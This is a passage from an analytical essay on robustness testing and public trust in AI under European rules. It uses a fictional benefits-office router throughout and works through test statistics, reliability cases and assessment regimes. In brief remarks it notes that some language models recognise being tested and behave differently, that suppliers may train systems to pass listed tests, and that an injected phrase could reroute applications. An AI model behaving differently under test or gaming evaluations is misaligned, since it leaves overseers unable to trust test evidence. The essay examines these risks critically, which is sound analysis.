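Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards are not enough on their own, because the right test depends on the use, the data and the model. They compare two neural networks that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested the first, which looks for kidney cancer, against six kinds of adversarial attack at three strengths each. Others trained the second, which looks for signs of tuberculosis, on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both tests were reasonable, but neither team could have learned what it needed from the other's test. A standard broad enough to cover both may leave so much to interpretation that suppliers comply only superficially.

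One proposal is to keep general standards for principles and vocabulary, and to add a layer for each field that lists relevant perturbations, their causes and possible remedies. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests, to which suppliers could propose additions, so that guidance could be updated between editions of a standard. The Commission's request to the standards bodies partly supports this approach, since it calls for specifications for particular uses where relevant, and for at least a range of technical options that suppliers can choose from.

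There is also a good case for general standards. Tamponi and colleagues report that the Commission's Joint Research Centre wants a small number of them, with special provisions for a sector only when strictly necessary. Without them, a company that sells the same document reader to hospitals, banks and benefits offices would have to follow three sets of rules. General standards are also easier to maintain, and the committee writing them is already more than a year late and cannot take on many more. With detailed lists, suppliers may also train their systems to pass the listed tests and neglect everything else.

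The critics are most convincing on tolerances. A general standard can require a supplier to set a threshold before testing, as ISO's 2025 draft does, but a supplier that chooses its own threshold can choose one it will pass. It is probably worth writing specialised standards first for fields where many similar systems do similar harm when they fail, such as medical imaging. In other fields, a general standard could at least require suppliers to state and justify their metric, perturbations and tolerance. The proposed repository would need independent editors, because suppliers have an interest in recommending easy tests.

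### What a test without failures proves

Suppose the office tests a much better router on 300 urgent applications and it finds them all. If the router's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a router makes no errors in 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is just under 1%. A router with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. At an office that receives 2,000 urgent applications a year, a router that passed them all could still miss nearly 20 families.

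Showing that a system rarely fails takes a lot of testing. To support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the office needs about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. If the claim is about urgent applications, and one application in 20 is urgent, the office would have to collect 600,000 applications to find 30,000 urgent ones.

The trials must also be independent. If the office scans 30 applications ten times each, it has 300 results, but they may provide little more evidence than 30 would, since a router that can read an application once can probably read it again. Thirty trials without a failure support an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate.

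Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, in which engineers concentrate on the conditions most likely to cause trouble. Suppose one application in 200 is badly blurred. If the router passes 150 trials on badly blurred urgent applications, its failure rate on them is probably below 2%. Because only 1 in 200 applications is badly blurred, bad blur would then probably cause failures in fewer than 1 in 10,000 applications. The 150 trials support that figure for only one cause of failure, and only if the office's estimate of how often bad blur occurs is right.

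None of these calculations hold when somebody chooses the input. Suppose one phrase in 100,000 sends an ordinary application to the urgent queue. A test with 300 random phrases has a 99.7% chance of missing it. Once the broker finds the phrase, he can put it in every letter, and the failure rate on his letters will be 100%.

The limit also applies only to the conditions that the test sampled. Three hundred successes on the old form, or even 30,000, are no evidence of a 1% limit on the new one. Some language models can also recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently, so their test results are weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

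### The reliability case

A test result is easier to judge if the supplier states exactly what it is evidence for. Engineers do this in a reliability case, a written argument that a system will perform dependably under stated conditions. Pan and colleagues filled one in for self-driving cars that four companies tested in California. The companies had to report each disengagement, which is when a car leaves autonomous mode. The table compares this case with a possible one for the fictional router.

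| Element | California road tests | Benefits router |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Driving on public roads under the testing rules | Sending urgent applications to the urgent team |
| Operating envelope | California, December 2017 to November 2019 | Current form, typed or handwritten, from the office's own scanners |
| Failure | A disengagement, which is not a crash | An urgent application in the ordinary queue |
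| Metrics | Disengagements per mile and their trend | Recall on clean and blurred pages |
| Evidence | Reports that companies had to file | 300 urgent applications, no failures |
| Monitoring | Monthly rate against mileage | Clerks reread a random sample from the ordinary queue |
| Limits and renewal | Ignores differences between vehicles; collisions need separate analysis | No evidence on new forms or deliberate attacks; retest after any relevant change |

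The definition of failure has to cover how a system works as well as what it produces. Pan and colleagues would count it as a failure if an AI agent paid the right applicant but opened three other people's records while doing so, and as a success if a system recognised that it lacked the information to answer and passed the case to a person. A supplier who defines failure differently can get a better score on the same test.

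The operating envelope is the range of conditions for which the claim holds. It includes the intended users, the expected inputs, the tools the system depends on and any attacks it should withstand. The router may still handle an application outside the envelope correctly, but the supplier has offered no evidence that it will.

Test evidence is no longer valid once a component changes. Pan and colleagues call for new tests of the affected parts when a prompt, tool or workflow changes, as well as when the model does. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure and its language model presents it as current. A technician follows the procedure and the repair goes wrong, although no single component seems to have failed. An office that uses a model on its supplier's servers may not know when the model has changed, so its contract should require the supplier to notify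 it.

Incident reports add to the evidence once a system is in use, but a count of incidents means little without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or tasks completed. In the California tests, Waymo's cars had 224 disengagements and Zoox's had 58, but Waymo's cars had driven so much farther that their rate was about a seventh of Zoox's (0.083 per 1,000 miles against 0.593). These rates still need to be compared with care, because disengagements don't include dangerous behaviour that nobody interrupted.

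Trends in disengagement rates are also easy to misread. After correcting for extra variation in the monthly counts, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish Waymo's apparent fall of about 2% a month from chance. The counts varied about twice as much as they would if disengagements were independent random events, and a simple analysis that assumes they are makes the fall look like probable progress. The falls at Cruise and Pony AI, of about 7% and 14% a month, were still distinguishable from chance after the correction.

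Failure rates for AI agents are mostly unavailable. Incident registries describe what went wrong, which helps engineers learn how agents can fail. But they don't record how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, so ten reported failures could come from a hundred tasks or ten million.

### Self-assessment and outside checks

For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, suppliers assess their own systems. According to the amending regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union, biometric uses, such as remote identification, are the only ones in Annex III that currently involve outside assessment bodies. The router's supplier could therefore carry out its own assessment.

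For AI in regulated products, the assessment procedure depends on the law for that product. If that law lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer may do so only if it has also applied standards, or the Commission's substitute specifications, that cover all the AI requirements. Those requirements include Article 15, so the delay to the robustness standard could push some manufacturers towards outside assessment.

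Self-assessment is useful because the supplier knows the system, has complete access to it and can test it every week at little cost. But the supplier also chooses the test and profits from a pass. Even an honest supplier can mislead itself. Suppose it develops 20 versions of a router, each of which misses 1% of urgent applications, and tests each version on a separate set of 300 urgent applications. Any one version has only a 5% chance of a clean result, but the chance that at least one of the 20 gets one is about 64%. If the supplier sells that version and reports only its result, the buyer will believe that the failure rate is probably below 1%. The documentation should therefore list every test, including the failures.

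An outside assessor can choose test cases that the supplier has not seen, but what the assessor can find depends on their access to the system. An assessor who receives only documents can check whether the supplier's claims are consistent and whether the tests match the intended use. One who can submit pages can repeat the blur tests and try some attacks. Formal proofs and the strongest attacks usually require the model's internal numbers, which suppliers may be reluctant to share. A certificate should state which kind of access the assessor had.

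If suppliers choose and pay their outside assessors, a strict assessor may lose business to a lenient one. The amended Act partly addresses this for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. When such a system needs an outside assessment, the EU's AI Office is generally responsible for it. The Commission assigns the work to an assessment body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, and can withdraw the work if the body does it badly. The supplier still pays the body directly but no longer controls who gets the work, so the body has less reason to please the supplier.

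The buyer can also be a valuable outside checker. Researchers at the University of Michigan exposed the weakness of the Epic sepsis model because they had its scores for their own patients and knew which of them had developed sepsis. A certificate can't show how the router will perform on this office's forms and scanners. The office would learn more from a month's trial in which clerks also read every application.

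The last step is publication. Article 15 requires accuracy figures in the instructions for use, which the office receives but claimants normally don't. The office could publish its whole reliability case, including the failures, the date of the last test and the changes since then, except for the wording of successful attacks, which it should withhold because the broker could copy it. It can safely publish how many attempts the testers made and how many succeeded.

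## Whether robustness leads to public trust

Suppose the benefits office publishes its reliability case, and the router has passed every test in it. Whether a claimant ought to trust the router depends on how good that evidence is, but her actual trust may depend on other things, such as how the office treated her last year. The explanatory report calls robustness a precondition of *justified* public trust, so its claim is about whether she ought to trust the router. Governments that want people to use AI also care about whether she will trust it.

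### The precondition argument

The drafters give no argument for their claim, but it is easy to reconstruct one:

1. People should rely on a system only as far as evidence shows that it works in the conditions in which they depend on it.
2. Those conditions include noise, change and attempts at deception.
3. Most people cannot check how a system copes with these conditions, so they need evidence from others.

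If all three are true, the public cannot have justified trust in a system unless somebody has evidence of its robustness and the public has good reason to believe it.

The first premise does not require proof. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher O'Neill (2002) argues that people need trust because all guarantees are incomplete, and that anyone who has proof does not need to trust. A few hundred successful trials can therefore justify some trust in the router. The claimant who has no alternative is a harder case. She will use the router however bad it is, because she gets no money if she doesn't apply, so her reliance on it is sensible but isn't trust.

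The evidence also has to show that the service the applicant depends on is robust, but not that every part of it is. If clerks reread every application on the day it arrives, the office can serve her well even though the AI system that routes applications fails on blurred pages.

The second premise is true of most public services, but the conditions differ between services. A system that sorts identical printed labels in a locked warehouse may never encounter a dishonest broker, so evidence that it could resist one would give people little more reason to trust it.

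The third premise moves the problem from the router to the people who vouch for it. Suppose a claimant thinks at first that the router is as likely to be fragile as robust. A strict assessor gives certificates to 95% of robust routers and 10% of fragile ones. The probability that a certified router is robust is then

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.95}{0.5\times 0.95+0.5\times 0.10}\approx 0.90.$$

If a lenient assessor passes 80% of fragile routers, the figure is only 0.54, so she learns almost nothing from the certificate. But she may be able to judge the assessor. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, mention the idea that laypeople can look at how experts behave, including whether they accept outside review. That doesn't end the regress, since the outside reviewers have to be trusted too. O'Neill thinks there is no complete answer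 to who guards the guardians, and that at some point people have to trust.

On this argument, robustness is necessary but not sufficient for justified trust, at least where a person depends on the system working in difficult conditions. But people often trust without such a basis. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) gives the example of Bernie Madoff, who conned hundreds of people out of billions of dollars over almost two decades.

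### What makes trust well placed

O'Neill's remedy for cases like Madoff's is to aim for well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust rather than more trust. People can achieve that only by judging trustworthiness first. "Trust is the response", she writes in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*. In the 2017 briefing she names three things to judge: honesty, competence, and reliability in both.

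Robustness tests are mostly evidence of competence. A supplier that built 20 routers and reported only the one that passed may have a competent product, but it has not been honest, and a claimant who learned of this would have reason to doubt its other figures.

O'Neill also doubts that publication is enough, because published material is often hard to get or understand for people with little time or knowledge. A 300-page test report on the office's website is transparent in her sense but useless to most claimants. It would help them more to know how many urgent applications the router missed last year, who counted them, and who to call with questions. Her test is whether people can trace a specific claim to its source and do some checks on it.

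O'Neill is also wary of targets. Hospitals under pressure to cut waiting lists have reason to favour the procedures that shorten the lists fastest, and suppliers can likewise be tempted to favour the changes that raise their robustness test scores fastest. She notes that reported mistrust grew in the same years as auditing against such targets. This is weak evidence that auditing caused the mistrust, particularly as she argues that polls are a poor measure of trust.

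Engineers came to study trust through their work on accidents and control rooms. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust differs from reliance, which is a behaviour, so a clerk may trust the router and still read a page herself because she has time. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, while too much leads to misuse and too little to disuse.

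Lee and See add two refinements that apply well to robustness. "Resolution" is how sharply trust responds to differences in capability. If the router's recall is 95% on clean scans and 60% on blurred ones, but a clerk trusts it almost equally on both, her trust has poor resolution. "Specificity" is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A clerk with specific trust would rely on the router for typed forms but not for handwritten ones, and would reconsider when the new form arrived.

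Neither refinement considers what causes trust, which is central to *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020). On its account, people trust a system to keep a particular "contract", such as finding urgent applications or treating applicants of different races alike. The system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and trust is warranted if that capability causes it. Researchers can test this by measuring people's trust, changing how trustworthy the system actually is, and measuring trust again.

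Suppose clerks rate their trust in the router at 8 out of 10. For a month of practice applications, researchers secretly replace it with a version that has much lower recall. If the rating drops to 4, a good part of the original trust was warranted. If it stays at 8, the trust came from something else, perhaps the look of the interface. Even a rating that drops may have been too high to begin with, so this test complements Lee and See's idea of calibration but cannot replace it.

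Claimants never see the router at work, so if the office publishes nothing, their trust would stay the same however bad the router became. By this test, their trust is unwarranted even if the router is excellent. Publication can fix this, but only through what Jacovi and Miller call extrinsic trust, which is essentially trust in the evaluation. For that trust to be warranted, the test cases must resemble real use, conditions must not change much afterwards, and the metric must represent the contract. A redesigned form violates the second requirement, and using overall accuracy to measure how well the router finds urgent cases violates the third.

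### Is trust in a machine a mistake?

Some philosophers think it is a category mistake to talk of trusting machines. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, lists what trust between people involves. We have confidence in the people we trust, think them competent and are vulnerable to what they do. We also expect them to act from goodwill or commitment, and may feel betrayed by them. AI can meet the first three conditions, but it feels no goodwill, and nobody can sensibly blame it. People may be disappointed when a lift is out of order, but it would be odd for them to feel betrayed. Ryan concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, and that calling it trustworthy diverts responsibility from the companies that build and use it.

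There are several replies. *Trust in Medical AI* distinguishes trust between humans from trust between humans and AI, but finds that both share a core that includes reliance, risk and vulnerability. *Beyond the algorithm* describes an account by Simion and Kelp in which trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. On this account, an AI system's obligations come from its functions, which are what its designers intended it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. Goodwill can strengthen trustworthiness on this view but isn't required. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats "trusting AI" as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it.

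The precondition argument holds whichever view is right, because its first premise is about reliance. Ryan's opponents can say that the claimant trusts the router. Ryan can say that she relies on the router and trusts the office, and that evidence of robustness helps her do both. His version seems more useful in practice. When an urgent application goes missing, Simion and Kelp can say that the router failed to meet an obligation, but the claimant needs someone who can apologise, pay her and fix the fault.

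Ryan also quotes O'Neill's remark that people sometimes trust those with a poor record, as when they sign a peace treaty with an enemy who broke the last one. This objection looks more damaging, because it implies that trust does not require knowledge of past reliability. But one reason to trust a former enemy is that being counted on may change how they behave, whereas a router does not perform better because a claimant is counting on it. The remark does apply to the office, which might deserve a second chance under new managers.

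### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

Another criticism concerns who decides that a system is good enough. Laux and colleagues found that the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Experts, mostly the developers' own, judge whether the risk is acceptable before the system goes on sale. Laux and colleagues object that trustworthiness needs continuing checks, communication and accountability, and that a label cannot confer it in advance.

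They also note that studies have found that trust in the institutions that manage a risk is correlated with acceptance of the risk, but not which causes the other. If trust leads to acceptance, the AI Act can't create trust in AI unless people already trust the Act. If acceptance leads to trust, much depends on how AI turns out in practice and what citizens already think of it.

This criticism applies directly to robustness testing, because every robustness claim includes a tolerance, and setting a tolerance means judging how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the router misses 40 of 2,000 urgent applications a year, which is within a 2% limit. If 200 of the 2,000 are in Bengali and the router misses 30 of those, it misses 15% of urgent applications in Bengali and about 0.6% of the rest. An engineer could truthfully report that the router passed, even though Bengali speakers would have good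 reason not to trust it.

Defenders of the Act have two answers. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* presents certification as a division of labour in which regulators oversee the certification process, and people who can't assess a high-risk system themselves use its CE mark as a rule of thumb. According to *Beyond trustworthy AI*, the Act sets no explicit policy goal concerning human trust, so it is perhaps unfair to fault it for not producing any. The Act also requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, which partly meets the demand for continuing checks.

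These answers don't help with the Bengali applications. A mark that combines many people's risks into one verdict can be accurate for the average applicant but misleading for some others. The office could do much to fix this by publishing results for each group and letting claimants' organisations help set the tolerance.

### How people react to errors

People who watch a machine work generally trust it more when it performs better. Lee and See describe experiments in simplified versions of real plants, where participants could run a pump themselves or leave it to an automatic controller. Trust fell after a fault and recovered gradually once the controller worked again. In the model that fitted these results, a fault has its largest effect immediately, and the effect then fades exponentially. As a hypothetical example, if a fault lowered trust by 20 points on a 100-point scale and half of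 the remaining loss disappeared each day, trust would still be 2.5 points below its original level after three days. The model explained between 60% and 86% of the variation in how operators relied on the controller.

A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one. This makes sense, since people can work around a constant error. Clerks can keep handwritten forms away from a router that always misreads handwriting, but they can't tell which pages to keep away from one that fails on a random twentieth of them. Automation that began badly and then improved also earned less trust than its later performance deserved, so if an office installs a router before fixing its faults, staff may still trust it too little long after it works.

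Lee and See also report signs that trust collapses below some level of reliability, but estimates of that level range from 60% to 90%, depending on the system and setting. Sabotage affected trust differently from hardware or software failures, which suggests that a successful attack by the broker could damage trust in a different way than a dusty scanner would.

The operators in these experiments saw the machine succeed and fail many times, whereas most claimants see one decision. If a good router misses 2% of urgent applications and a bad one misses 10%, a claimant who submits one urgent application has a 98% chance of having it caught by the good router and a 90% chance with the bad one. She can hardly tell them apart from her own experience. The link between robustness and trust found among operators may therefore not hold for claimants unless somebody collects the results and reports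 them.

Research on the wider public is less consistent. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", a tendency to trust an algorithm's opinion less than a person's even when the algorithm is more accurate. Laux and colleagues review later work with mixed results. Kennedy and colleagues found that people gave algorithms more weight than human advisers, even experts, when weighing advice on geopolitical events and on whether offenders would reoffend. Yalcin and colleagues found that Americans trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones, although they accepted that an algorithm might be quicker and cheaper.

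The type of task may explain some of this. In Aoki's research in Japan, people initially trusted a government chatbot less for questions about parenting than for questions about sorting waste. More people preferred a care plan made with AI's help when told that a human was still involved in the decision. The robustness of the chatbot and the planning software did not vary between groups of respondents, so the task and human involvement affected trust by themselves.

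Surveys suggest that dependability still matters to people. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people around the world, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. The category covered invented facts, inaccuracies and the burden of checking, so it included everyday mistakes as well as failures under noise or attack. A list of concerns also doesn't show what would relieve them.

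O'Neill doubts polls about trust, noting that people tell pollsters they mistrust hospital consultants and then complain when their operations are late. She would judge people's trust by what they do, but only where they have a choice, because she thinks behaviour is otherwise poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. A benefits office is therefore mistaken to cite rising use of its online form as a sign of public trust if the form is the only way to apply.

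### When good performance makes people careless

People can also trust AI too much. Paragraph 75 of the Council of Europe's explanatory report describes people who place "unjustified trust in machines", ignore their own contrary judgement and approve outputs without questioning them. The report's commentary on discrimination lists this as one of the ways bias enters the use of AI. At the benefits office, a clerk who approves whatever the router suggests would pass on all its errors, including those about Bengali applications.

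Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew relied on the system and didn't intervene.

Reliability itself encourages people to overlook a system's failures. In experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who had to monitor highly reliable automation while doing other tasks tended to miss its failures. In another study, people whose only task was monitoring caught almost all of them. To test whether inexperienced participants or unrealistically frequent faults explained the result, researchers repeated the experiment with experienced pilots and with rare faults, and found the same pattern.

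A more robust router can thus leave the office no better off. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the old router misroutes 100 of every 1,000 applications and wary clerks catch 90 of these, so 10 errors get through. A new router misroutes only 20, but the clerks have come to trust it and catch just 8, so 12 get through. Any office that relies on human review should measure how many errors the clerks catch as well as how accurate the router is.

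Watching less closely is sometimes reasonable. Lee and See mention the view that operators may be weighing the effort of monitoring against the chance of a failure, and reading 1,000 applications to find 20 errors is a lot of work. It becomes a problem when clerks keep the same habits after conditions change. In one flight simulation, ten minutes of manual control markedly improved people's later detection of failures, so the office could have clerks sort a batch by hand every week.

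Trust can also grow for reasons unrelated to performance. In an online survey of over 1,400 people, a website's credibility depended heavily on things such as a quick response, a street address and photographs of the organisation, all of which a supplier of bad software could easily provide.

### Distrust of a system that works

People can also trust a good system too little. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits. Such distrust can persist because people who don't use a system get few chances to see it work.

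People can still have good reason to distrust a robust system. Laux and colleagues note that groups that have suffered discrimination may reasonably doubt signs of trustworthiness that others accept. They also cite the Dutch authorities' use of algorithms to predict welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods, one of several public uses of automated decisions that were widely criticised and ended. Someone from such a neighbourhood has reason to ask why the office wants the router before asking how well it reads blurred pages.

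The evidence is mixed on whether giving people more information would help. British government researchers, whose work Drew reported in 2016, found that consulting the public could lower trust if it highlighted too many hypothetical risks, and that people with more technical knowledge were sometimes more suspicious. But pilots who knew that a device for predicting the paths of aircraft was not fully reliable adjusted their trust and divided their attention sensibly between its predictions and the raw data. The pilots could act on what they had learned. Similarly, a claimant who reads that the router often fails on photographed forms can use the office's scanner instead, while a list of twenty remote dangers would only worry her.

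Accurate information that lowers trust in a poor router is a success by O'Neill's standard. A government that measures success by uptake will see it as a failure and may be tempted to publish less.

### Redress, accountability and confidence in institutions

Trust can also rest on redress, the chance to have a wrong decision corrected. Suppose an office uses a router to identify urgent applications, and those it misses normally wait 42 days. If the router misses 2% of urgent applications and claimants have no way to complain, the average delay is 0.02 × 42 = 0.84 days per urgent application. If another office's router misses 5% but the office corrects every miss within two days, the average delay is at most 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 days. A claimant would have good reason to prefer the second office, even though its router makes more mistakes.

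But this assumes that every family notices the mistake and complains. If only half do, the average delay in the second office is

$$0.05\times(0.5\times 2+0.5\times 42)=1.1\ \text{days},$$

which is worse than in the first. Redress can stand in for robustness when people can see the error and the harm is reversible. It is little use to someone who doesn't know that she was in the wrong queue, and two days are already too long for a family without food.

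Accountability means that some person or body has to answer for what the system does. Laux and colleagues find a consensus in the normative literature that well-placed trust in public-sector AI requires institutions of public accountability. An oversight body has little evidence to go on without robustness tests, and the office using the system can ignore bad test results if there is no such body.

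Fairness overlaps with robustness when noise or a new form affects some groups more than others, but a router can be perfectly stable and still apply an unfair rule. Fairness is also harder to certify than robustness. Jacovi and Miller point out that formal measures of fairness capture different aspects of it and that no solution satisfies them all.

How much people actually trust an AI system may depend more on their confidence in institutions than on test results. In a survey that Laux and colleagues review, Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans which institutions they trusted to develop and manage AI in the public interest. University researchers came first, followed by the US military. Federal and state governments ranked below most technology companies, and Facebook came last. The survey took place shortly after a scandal involving Facebook, which shows how much such rankings can depend on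 events unrelated to a system's performance. Good performance also does not obviously increase trust in the institution that uses the system. A survey of Chinese citizens who had just used a tax office's voice robot found no significant link between using it and trusting the government.

### A robust system with a harmful purpose

The explanatory report acknowledges that some states misuse AI for repression. If a camera system can identify protesters in rain, in the dark and when they cover their faces, it is robust to noise, unexpected conditions and deception. Every improvement in that robustness makes the system more dangerous to the people it watches.

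Whether people should trust a robust face recognition system that police use on protesters depends on who they are and what they are trusting it to do. In Jacovi and Miller's terms, the system is trustworthy to the contract "identify this face" but not to "respect people's rights". On Lee and See's definition, the police can trust it because it helps them achieve their goals, but the protesters cannot. O'Neill also leaves room for refusing trust, since she calls honesty, competence and reliability indispensable but not the only standards that matter.

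Resistance to deception is good for the public only when the system does something the public has reason to want. Protesters monitored by facial recognition, for example, may fear the system because they are quite certain it works. A mask that fools the camera protects them, although an engineer would record it as a successful attack.

The office could turn the benefits router against claimants in the same way, by retraining it to pick out those whose payments would be easiest to stop. The router might still read blurred pages as well as before and resist every trick the broker knows. A claimant who had trusted it last year because of its test results would have good reason to stop trusting it, even though its robustness scores had not changed.
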